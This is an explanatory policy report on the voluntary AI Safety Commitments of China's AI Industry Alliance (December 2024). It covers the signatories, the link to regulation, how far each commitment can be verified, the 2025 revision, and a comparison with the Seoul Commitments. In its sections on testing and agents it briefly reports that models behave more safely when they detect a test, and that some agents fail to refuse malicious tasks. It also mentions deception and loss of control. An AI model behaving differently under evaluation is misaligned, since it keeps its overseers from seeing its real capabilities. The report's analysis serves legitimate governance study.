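# The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, December 2024

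## Who organised the commitments, who signed them and what weight they carry

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) are six voluntary promises that a group of Chinese companies made in December 2024 about managing the risks of the AI systems they build. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the state, launched them. They were announced on 24 December with the support of 17 companies, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. In outline, the companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks and do safety research.

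In the preamble to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies describe the commitments as "industry self-regulation" and place themselves under "the oversight of all stakeholders". The document mentions no regulator, penalty or deadline, and assigns no body to carry out the oversight. The Commitments therefore bind nobody formally, and any practical influence depends largely on who backs them.

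### The alliance, the think tank and the ministry

The AIIA is more closely tied to the state than an ordinary trade association. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, trace its founding in October 2017 to a group of institutions led by four central bodies: the state planning commission, the science ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They found that 511 of its 567 named members were companies, but that state-owned enterprises and government members held nearly half the places in the top tier of vice-chairs. The alliance had grown to 1,439 members by February 2026 (SESEC, *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, 2026).

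Outside observers describe the alliance's link to the government in different ways. In New America's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier AIIA pledge, the translators called the alliance "pseudo-official". Concordia AI says the alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under MIIT. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) goes further, describing CAICT as the alliance's de facto leader.

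In July 2025 CAICT helped to launch a revised, seven-point version of the pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that includes CAICT. In the announcement, CAICT described itself as the AIIA's secretariat and its president, Yu Xiaohui, as the AIIA's secretary-general. MIIT oversees CAICT, which staffs the AIIA, but MIIT did not sign the Commitments itself, and all the signatories are companies.

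Members have financial reasons to stay on good terms with the AIIA. Luong and Arnold report that it has run competitions whose finalists receive state money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI contest, iDeepWise, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Sums like these could determine whether a start-up survives, but they would matter little to Alibaba or Tencent.

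### The seventeen signatories

The English list gives the companies' registered names, a few of which don't include the brand name. For example, "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" is DeepSeek. The table lists all 17 under the names most readers know.

| Kind of company | Signatories | Registered names that hide the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent | Volcano Engine (ByteDance) |
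| Model start-ups | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI | DeepQuest (DeepSeek), Xiyu (MiniMax), Zero One Everything (01.AI) |
| Older AI firms | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime | |
| Telecoms | China Mobile, China Telecom | |
| Security software | 360 | |

Two of these signatures come from subsidiaries. Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business, and China Telecom signed through its AI company. The Commitments have no clause on whether a subsidiary's promise binds the rest of its group, so it is unclear whether they cover models built by other parts of ByteDance.

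The signatories also do different kinds of work. DeepSeek and Zhipu train large general-purpose models, while Megvii and SenseTime became known for facial recognition and China Mobile runs a phone network. A promise to test models before release therefore commits each company to something quite different.

Several well-known developers did not sign, most notably Moonshot AI, but also Baichuan and ModelBest. Their absence is weak evidence of their views on safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, describes a Beijing conference in June 2024 at which the heads of four leading start-ups discussed AI safety. Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, Moonshot's raised the possibility that a model could have its own intentions, and ModelBest's talked about the risks of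 putting models into robots. The fourth speaker came from Zhipu, the only one of the four companies to sign in December. The AIIA described the 17 signatories as the "first companies to sign", and others joined in 2025.

### Safety, security and one Chinese word

The word translated as "safety" in the pledge's title is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Chinese writers can use it without choosing between the two meanings, but translators into English have to decide how to render it, and their decisions have differed. New America's translators wrote "secure/safe". In the first commitment, *anquan* teams (安全团队) became "safety teams" in the English version of December 2024 and "security and safety teams" in that of July 2025.

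The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which specialists writing in English usually distinguish. They use "safety" for matters of harm an AI system might do, including harm its developers never intended, and "security" for protecting the system and its data from attackers. Chinese policy also uses *anquan* in a third sense, "content security" (内容安全), which Sheehan describes as largely a matter of using AI to detect illegal material.

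In April 2024 the AIIA launched an "AI Safety Benchmark" with CAICT, covering science and technology ethics, data security and content security. Concordia AI judged that the alliance's benchmarks dealt mostly with the usual content concerns, though this one included questions about whether a model showed "anti-humanity inclinations".

A company with a cybersecurity department and content reviewers could therefore fairly say that it had an *anquan* team before it signed the Commitments. A foreign reader who takes "safety team" to mean researchers checking whether a model deceives its developers may be imagining something the company never promised. Some of the Commitments' wording does cover risks of that kind, such as a line about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). But the word *anquan* alone doesn't show that a company means this kind of safety,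 so anyone checking on a signatory has to ask which sense it intends.

### What the law already required

Chinese law already regulated the signatories' public products. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI services of July 2023, a developer must register a chatbot or image generator with the government before offering it to the public. The developer first runs a safety and security assessment, testing the model against a bank of questions. It then gives the internet regulators access to the model so that they can check its performance themselves. Both the provincial and the national authorities have to approve. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and counts 238 systems that registered in 2024, which brought the total since the rules appeared to 302.

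The questions follow a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. They mainly cover content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. The document also mentions longer-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but the assessment does not focus on them.

So for a company with a registered chatbot, promising to test its model for forbidden content before release added little. The Commitments go beyond registration by covering who inside the company is responsible for risk, how it defends its servers, what it tells the public about a model's limits, and what research it does on agents and robots. There was also little law on the most severe risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that China was joining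 international talks on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) without imposing binding frontier safety requirements on its own developers. In that area, a voluntary pledge was more or less the only constraint on them.

### Do AIIA pledges turn into regulation?

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) gives two reasons to take the Commitments more seriously than their form suggests. The first is that MIIT backs them, and industry initiatives in China tend to follow government priorities. The second is the AIIA's record. In 2019 and 2020, working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an industry self-discipline pledge, and Singer says these became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, a signatory in 2024 might reasonably treat the Commitments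 as an early draft of future law.

Sheehan's history of those rules is the fullest. It comes from the same think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, so the two sources are not entirely independent, but it is far more detailed and supports a weaker claim.

In this history, the initial push came from the Communist Party. In late 2016 the founder of ByteDance said in an interview that its news app, Toutiao, needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* replied in an editorial that algorithms made editors even more necessary. The paper's website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In early 2019 the CAC then asked the AIIA to set up a committee, led by CAICT, to study AI's role in online content.

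The committee drafted a pledge for recommendation algorithms that committed companies to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements, which by 2020 had become a certificate that news apps could apply for. Sheehan calls the pledges, standards and certificates together "a rough sketch" of where the rules were heading. The committee also collected examples of deepfake technology and worked on ways to detect it, but Sheehan describes no deepfake pledge.

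Much of the content of the final rules came from other people. Advisers who worked on the drafting told Sheehan that the protections for delivery workers go back to a September 2020 magazine exposé that caused a public outcry. A ban on using algorithms for monopolistic ends probably came from the market regulator. A report by Tencent's research institute first popularised the term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the title of the second regulation. The CAC had already issued two cruder sets of rules on the same subjects in late 2019, when the AIIA's committee was in its first year.

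It is also not certain which pledge Singer means. In May 2019 the AIIA published a draft of a general Joint Pledge on AI industry self-discipline, which seems to be a different text from the pledge on recommendation algorithms. The name Singer gives matches the general pledge more closely. That draft has 18 articles on topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability. Under Article 5, developers would ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over. Among the main requirements Sheehan lists for the two regulations, the closest is a duty to allow manual intervention in lists of trending topics, which has a very different purpose. If Singer means the general pledge, it was a poor predictor of regulation.

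Singer is right about the order of events, but "foundation" is too strong. The AIIA's earlier work foreshadowed regulation because a regulator with the power to write rules had already decided to act and had asked for the groundwork. Before the Commitments, there was also a high-level call for action. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and Concordia AI expected the government to carry this out in some form. There is less evidence that a regulator asked for the Commitments. CAICT's July 2025 announcement gives no sign that one ordered the work, and CAICT's parent ministry, MIIT, only co-signed the final versions of the earlier rules, which the CAC had drafted.

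There is also no clear case, up to December 2026, of a rule or standard that incorporates the Commitments. The most likely way for this to happen is through MIIT's technical standards. The ministry set up a committee for AI standards in the same month as the Commitments, and by March 2025 the committee had drafted plans for standards on infrastructure security, data security, model security and governance. These headings overlap heavily with those of the Commitments. Concordia AI reported that the committee meant to finish in two to three years. By April 2026 it had issued 23 standards on all subjects and was preparing 261 more, with the AIIA acting as its link to industry, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). That account doesn't mention the Commitments. Any of the 261 could still include material from them, and a public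 summary would not necessarily show it.

*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models, covering concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The benchmark would give the state its own way to measure safety, but would not by itself require companies to pass it.

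More voluntary pledges have followed. At the AIIA's meeting in February 2026, an MIIT official asked for stronger industry self-regulation. In July the China Internet Association, a separate industry body, released a pact on personal data and AI agents that involved Baidu and other companies (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). On 4 November CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a "Self-Discipline Convention" on AI agents. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists its eight measures, which combine security defences and user protection with interoperability and the spread of agents through manufacturing.

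It is too early for any of this to refute Singer. Nearly three years passed between the CAC's request to the AIIA in early 2019 and the signing of the recommendation rules in December 2021, and the deep synthesis rules took almost a year longer. At the same pace, any binding rules that grew out of the Commitments would arrive in late 2027 or 2028.

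## What each commitment asks of a company and what would show it was kept

Until any binding rules arrive, signatories have only the text of the commitments to go by, which is six paragraphs of three or four sentences each. Most of the sentences commit a company to setting something up, such as a team or a response plan, but few describe how good it has to be. An outsider can therefore often check whether the team or plan exists, but not whether it works.

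### A safety team and a "realistic" baseline

Under the first commitment, a company appoints a leader responsible for AI safety and security and sets up specialised teams to assess risks. It manages risk from development to deployment and writes down how it identifies and reduces risks. The commitment sets no minimum for the teams' size, budget or seniority, and does not give them the power to delay a launch.

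The team's authority matters more than its existence. CAICT, a think tank, observes in its report on how industry should manage AI risks (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*, 2026) that large companies usually house AI safety in one business department, which then struggles to coordinate IT, research and legal staff elsewhere. A named leader on an organisation chart would show that a company had formally kept the promise, but a launch that the team changed or postponed would be better evidence.

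The same commitment requires companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". Each company chooses its own baseline level of safety risk and the risks it covers, and needn't publish it. The word "realistic" is also ambiguous. The July 2025 version uses the same English word, but in its Chinese text, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), the baselines are ones that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求). The Chinese doesn't specify whose needs, so a company could reasonably take them to be its own, whereas an English reader might expect a baseline that reflects real dangers.

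The examples in CAICT's report show how widely safety baselines can differ. For bottom lines that a company must not cross, CAICT cites Alibaba, which lists compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI, which grades models by how dangerous they are in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and bases deployment decisions on the grade. CAICT recommends doing both, but a signatory with only a compliance list would still have a baseline, even if nothing on the list ruled out a model that could help someone build a weapon.

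To check this promise, an outsider would need to see a baseline dated before the tests. Otherwise a company could test its model first and then set the baseline just above the result. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, covering organisation, processes and controls, which might eventually give outsiders a firmer basis for checking.

### Testing before release

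The second commitment is the most specific about timing. Red-teaming experts, who deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, must "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update". The commitment sets no pass mark and doesn't require companies to publish the results. It also doesn't define an update, so a company could decide that a small change to a live model doesn't count.

Companies are to give priority to testing large models' general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in "critical domains such as industry, education, healthcare, finance, and law". These tests are sensible because a hospital or bank would want to know how often a model hallucinates. CAICT's own measurements put the rate above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media.

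But this list is about making a product reliable. It clearly covers a test of whether a chatbot invents drug doses. It does not mention testing whether the chatbot could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or whether it deceives its developers. Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes the red-teaming as a way "to identify severe threats", but the text the China AI Industry Alliance published has no such phrase. A company may well test for severe threats, and "decision-making capabilities" might be read broadly enough to cover some of them, but a company that tests only for wrong answers in medicine and law has still kept the commitment.

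CAICT's guidance is somewhat broader. It calls for professional security teams to design attacks as a real attacker would, using many turns of conversation to extract private information or get the model to break its rules. It describes tests for deception as something to "explore" (探索). In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the new version adds coverage of deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this new range. The Commitments don't require anyone to take the benchmark, and CAICT has published its results without company names, so an outsider can't look up a signatory's score.

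The best public evidence would be a report, released with the model, on who attacked it, for how long, how often they succeeded and what the company changed in response. Even an honest report would have limits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. CAICT cites similar research, in which models with strong reasoning or memory behaved more safely when being tested. This is a reason to keep testing after release, but the second commitment requires no further test until the next update.

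### Data and infrastructure

The third and fourth commitments are close to ordinary cybersecurity, and a company that runs a cloud business would already need much of what they require. For data, a signatory needs a protection policy and technical tools to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how a model behaves. It must also encrypt operational data, control who can see it and stop its models from leaking it.

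One part of this commitment, "ensuring the accuracy and reliability of training data", is impossible to keep literally because large models learn from far more text than anyone could check. The Chinese verb in the July 2025 version, 把控, is closer to "keeping control of", which a company can do well or badly.

Outsiders can learn a little about a company's data from the model itself. CAICT cites Tsinghua University researchers who looked for traces of harmful training material in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models, the list of word fragments the models read and write. They put the pollution rate of the vocabulary's Chinese part at up to 46.6%. Researchers could study a signatory's open-weight model the same way, or try to make it repeat private data. But to tell whether the company encrypts its customers' files, they would need a report from an auditor with access.

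Under the fourth commitment, companies monitor the hardware and software that their AI runs on and conduct "regular and dynamic" penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. "Regular" could mean every week or every two years. Companies also need a response plan that assigns responsibilities and provides for improvements after an incident. They must "identify and report" vulnerabilities, but the commitment doesn't specify a recipient, so filing an internal ticket would meet the requirement.

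A company could help show that it kept this commitment by publishing security bulletins, a dated summary from an outside testing firm, or a frank account of an incident and the repairs. A lack of reported breaches is weaker evidence than it seems, because the signatories never promised to announce them. A company could also satisfy the wording with an emergency plan that nobody has rehearsed.

### Transparency and research

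The fifth commitment is the easiest to check, because keeping it means publishing something. Companies must disclose their safety governance measures, describe what a model can do and where its limits lie, and inform the public of risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". A technical report that lists many failed tests would comply, but a line in the terms of service warning that answers may be wrong would also satisfy the part about risks.

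This commitment also largely determines how much outsiders can learn about the other five. Under "governance measures", a company could disclose the safety team's powers, the risk baseline and the red-teaming results, but each company decides how much detail to give. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called the first disclosures "relatively generic".

Under the sixth commitment, companies agree to assess risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through robots or other machines). They also agree to share their findings with the public and build systems that follow the principle of "AI for good". Research that others can reproduce would be good evidence, particularly if it included unflattering results about the company's own products. But the commitment sets no minimum amount of work, so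 a company could meet most of it with one study of bias in its agents and a charitable app.

### No audit and no duty to stop

The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and it gives no right of access to the stakeholders who are supposed to oversee the signatories. When CAICT launched the July 2025 version, it planned to promote compliance through disclosure and "testing and verification" (测试验证). In January 2026, it still described testing whether companies' disclosures were true as future work.

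The voluntary form of the pledge doesn't explain this gap. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and other American companies signed an accord at the White House that is also voluntary and without penalties. According to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), the accord calls for independent outside reviewers and for a board committee at each company to make sure problems are fixed.

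The commitments also don't require a company to halt a release. A company that tests a model, finds that it exceeds the company's own baseline and releases it anyway hasn't clearly broken any of the six. The closest requirement, in the first commitment, is to have measures for "risk identification and mitigation", and the company could argue that a warning label was mitigation. The text has no risk threshold, meaning a level set in advance beyond which a developer promises to act or stop. Companies accepted thresholds of this kind at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

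### Two firms publish the same model

The first commitment requires "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" but does not define "appropriate". Suppose two signatories are each about to publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The models are equally capable, and both are good at programming and biology. The companies could take different safety measures and both claim to have kept the commitment.

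Open release makes this word important. A company that offers a chatbot from its own servers can filter the answers, suspend abusive users and fix the model quickly. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's computer. CAICT acknowledges that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models, so most of the protection has to come before release.

| Stage | What the text requires | The careful firm | The minimal firm |
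|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A "realistic" risk baseline | Sets a written limit on help with cyberattacks and pathogens before testing starts | Sets a maximum share of forbidden answers to a standard set of questions |
| Before release | Red-teaming by experts | Hires outside specialists for six weeks and has them try to retrain the model to remove its safeguards | Has its own staff ask medical and legal questions for three days |
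| Before release | Protection against data poisoning | Traces its data sources and investigates anomalies | Runs a standard filter and keeps the log |
| At release | "Appropriate" open-source measures | Withholds the parameters until the safeguards survive retraining | Adds a licence that forbids illegal use |
| At release | Information on limits and risks | Publishes its methods and the attacks that worked | Puts two paragraphs on the download page |
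| After release | Risk management and incident response | Watches for dangerous modified copies and warns users | Monitors its own servers and opens an email address for complaints |

Suppose anyone with a few hours and a rented computer can retrain either model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The careful firm discovers this and delays its release. The minimal firm never checks, but both firms comply, and the minimal firm could still publish its model even if it found the problem.

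Someone who read only the two firms' public statements would see that each had a safety team, a red-teaming exercise and a risk notice. The careful firm might even look worse, because only it published the attacks that succeeded.

It is also unclear how far a firm's responsibility extends after release. The fourth commitment covers software and hardware "used in AI system deployments" but doesn't specify whose deployments. CAICT describes a flaw in Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own machines. When people used it to run DeepSeek's models, it left a network port open by default with no login, so outside attackers could get in. The careful firm would publish instructions for running its model securely, while the minimal firm would leave this to the user.

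Attempts to define responsible open release have not settled what it involves. CAICT and partners including Ant Group launched an open-source safety initiative in July 2025. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists the initiative's four principles as safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international collaboration. Both invented firms could endorse all four. A proposal by two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, is more useful. Concordia AI reports that they would grade open models by capability and by how far they are likely to spread, with the highest grade for models that would pose serious threats in malicious hands. Such a rule could distinguish between the two firms, but it is a proposal to the Chinese state and isn't part of the pledge.

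### What changed in July 2025

The July 2025 Framework made only small changes to the first five commitments, such as replacing "user-uploaded database" with "user-uploaded knowledge base". It did not define "realistic" or "appropriate", set an interval for penetration tests or add a severe risk to the testing list.

In the rewritten sixth commitment, companies promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent potential abuse "in high-risk scenarios". Preventing abuse is a bigger promise than assessing it, but the text defines neither phrase. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the launch that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which hints at the intended meaning. A signatory could still take the phrases to mean much less severe abuse, such as fraud.

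The revision removed the sixth commitment's references to agents, embodied intelligence, bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Concordia AI judged that the new version puts slightly more focus on frontier safety. That seems right for misuse by people, but the revision is weaker on systems that act in ways their developers can't control, because "uncontrollable elements" was the only phrase in the original that plainly referred to such systems.

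Under the new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to join global discussions on AI safety, share their experience of managing risks, and support public education and skills training. Conference programmes and training courses would be enough to show they had done this. A method that a company shared and another developer then adopted would be stronger evidence.

The July 2025 Framework appears to be the latest general revision as of December 2026. CAICT's January 2026 report mentions it but still groups companies' disclosures under the original six headings.

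### Agents after the revision

Concordia AI reports that the AIIA led a separate set of agent safety commitments, which 13 Chinese companies signed in early February 2026, but does not name the companies or give the terms. SESEC's account of the alliance's plenary meeting on 3 February lists a green AI initiative and six research outputs but does not mention an agent pledge. Neither account shows whether the 13 companies include the main model developers or whether they promised anything about loss of control.

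CAICT's test results suggest that such a promise would have been useful. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' devices and found that they rarely produced harmful content, but that many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The AIIA has since turned to cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests, after an agent program called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China.

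Two more agent pledges followed later in 2026, the July pact on personal data and the convention of 4 November. DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) suggests three tests of whether the convention works: whether users know what they have authorised an agent to do, whether the agent's work leaves records, and whether someone can find and stop an operation that goes wrong. An outsider with an ordinary user account could try at least the first and last tests, while most of the December 2024 text allows less outside checking.

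## How the text compares with the Seoul Commitments

The Seoul Commitments, officially the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are an international pledge that 16 companies made seven months before the Chinese one, and they cover many of the same topics. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Both pledges are voluntary and have no penalties, but the Seoul Commitments contain risk thresholds and a promise to stop, which the Chinese text lacks.

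### What the Seoul Commitments require

The main requirement of the Seoul Commitments is that each company publish a safety framework explaining how it will handle severe risks from its frontier models. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The company assesses those risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to crossing the thresholds.

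If a model reaches a threshold, the company follows a process it set out in advance. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025).

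Much of this still depends on the company's judgement. It chooses its thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The Seoul Commitments don't define "severe". They also cover only frontier AI, meaning models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this would let a developer whose models are a year behind the leaders say the pledge doesn't apply to those models, even if they are dangerous.

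### Point by point

The Chinese column follows the December 2024 text, which the same archive holds as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general |
| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By experts before each release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as healthcare and law |
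| Risk limits | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples | A "realistic" baseline, which can stay private |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Add safeguards, and stop if they can't reduce the risk enough | No stated consequence |
| Internal responsibility | Assigned roles and "sufficient resources" | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure, run penetration tests and plan for incidents |
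| Open-source releases | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Public information | Capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and progress on the pledge | Capabilities, limits, fields of use, risks and governance measures |
| Research | Societal risks of frontier AI | Risks in new applications such as agents and robots |
| Deadline | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | None |

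The two texts agree most closely on internal responsibility, public information and research. Both also require red-teaming, but only the Seoul text directs it at severe threats. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) overstates the Chinese pledge's similarity to the Seoul text. It quotes the signatories as promising "continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle" and "alignment checks", but neither phrase appears in the English text of the six commitments.

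The Chinese text covers security more broadly than the Seoul text. Two of its six commitments cover data and infrastructure security, while the Seoul text's security provisions are mainly about preventing the theft of unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters). The Chinese text doesn't mention weights, and some of its signatories publish theirs anyway.

The line on open-source releases has no direct equivalent in the Seoul text, but the Seoul signatories' thresholds apply to any deployment of a frontier model, including an open release. A company that published a frontier model's weights would have to count the loss of control over them as part of the risk. The Chinese line covers more models, but requires only "appropriate" measures.

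The later Chinese version, the July 2025 Framework, does not close the gap on thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, compares the Framework with Western companies' safety frameworks. On setting a risk tolerance, the only Chinese text it quotes is the line on "realistic safety risk baselines". It marks the Framework "Not Applicable" on making that tolerance measurable.

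### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company tests a frontier model before release and finds that it gives someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon.

A Seoul signatory would first compare the result with the thresholds in its framework. The Seoul Commitments don't mention biological weapons, so a company could in theory have left them out of its thresholds. This would be hard to defend, because thresholds should align with international agreements the company's home government has joined, and China, like the United States, is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the EU also agreed a statement at the summit that gave helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe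 risk. China did not join that statement.

If the result crossed the threshold, the company would have to add safeguards, perhaps by removing the dangerous knowledge or blocking such requests, and then reassess the risk. It could release the model only if the remaining risk was below the threshold. If it couldn't reduce the risk that far, it would have to stop developing the model. It would also have to tell the public how it had applied its framework, but it could withhold details that would help an attacker and share them with its government instead.

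A company that had signed only the Chinese text would have far fewer obligations. Its own baseline might not cover biological weapons. It would need some process for reducing the risk, and would have to inform the public of "potential risks", for example in the model's documentation. If it planned to publish the weights, it would also need "appropriate" safety measures. It could then release the model even if the safeguards hardly worked. The text doesn't require it to tell the government or other developers what it found.

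A signatory of the July 2025 Framework would find this harder to defend, because signatories of that version promise to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". The text doesn't define the phrase, but most people would say it covers biological weapons.

A threshold can work without stopping a release, as Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction. As Zhang and colleagues describe, it strengthened the security of the model's weights and made the model harder to manipulate into giving forbidden answers before releasing it.

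The promise to stop has become less reliable since then. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

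All four companies are still Seoul signatories. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach to any of its eight numbered paragraphs if they publicly explain why. The promise to stop is in the fourth paragraph, so a company could argue that it may revise even this promise. That reading would greatly weaken the promise, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

### Explaining the likeness and the gap

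Singer infers from the similar promises and "sometimes identical language" that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. The texts give this some support. Besides its numbered paragraphs on thresholds, the Seoul text lists best practices that signatories agree to follow. Apart from a few items, this list and the Chinese text cover the same topics in the same order: red-teaming, security, public information about a model's capabilities and limits, research, and the use of AI to help with great challenges facing the world or society. The Chinese drafters had therefore probably seen the list.

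Some of the shared wording may come from pledges that predate the Seoul Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release announcing the Seoul Commitments, describes them as building on earlier pledges, including the US Voluntary Commitments and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Singer cites no drafter or document that would show where the wording came from, so direct borrowing from Seoul is plausible but unproven.

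Singer also sees the pledge as part of a wider pattern, in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. Singer's example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. On this view, a governance idea has lasting legitimacy only if Chinese officials can trace it to Chinese roots. This would help explain why China needed its own pledge even though the organisers of the Seoul Commitments had already approached Chinese companies.

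Concordia AI also sees similarities in transparency and foundational safety research, but doesn't claim that one text came from the other. It says the Seoul Commitments "place greater emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds", which understates the difference, because the Chinese text has no thresholds.

It is harder to establish why the thresholds are missing. Singer suggests that they might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to use AI to boost the economy and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, to show that it wasn't overregulating. Singer offers this only as a possibility, and there is evidence for and against it.

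The drafters almost certainly knew about thresholds, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for leaving them out. When CAICT, the state think tank behind the pledge, later asked signatories about their safety work, it referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which both use thresholds. But thresholds do not seem to have been taboo in China. Two more Chinese companies accepted them by joining the Seoul Commitments about six weeks after the domestic pledge. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that could trigger limits on a model's development or release.

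Beijing might still have been happy for researchers to propose red lines without wanting a ministry-backed pledge to impose them on the whole industry. Another guess is that the pledge had to be more general than one written for developers of frontier models so that all 17 signatories could sign it. They include two telecoms companies and several firms known for facial recognition or other specialised products.

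### The firms that signed both

Three companies have signed both pledges. Zhipu joined the Seoul Commitments at the start. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). This brought the number of Seoul signatories to 20.

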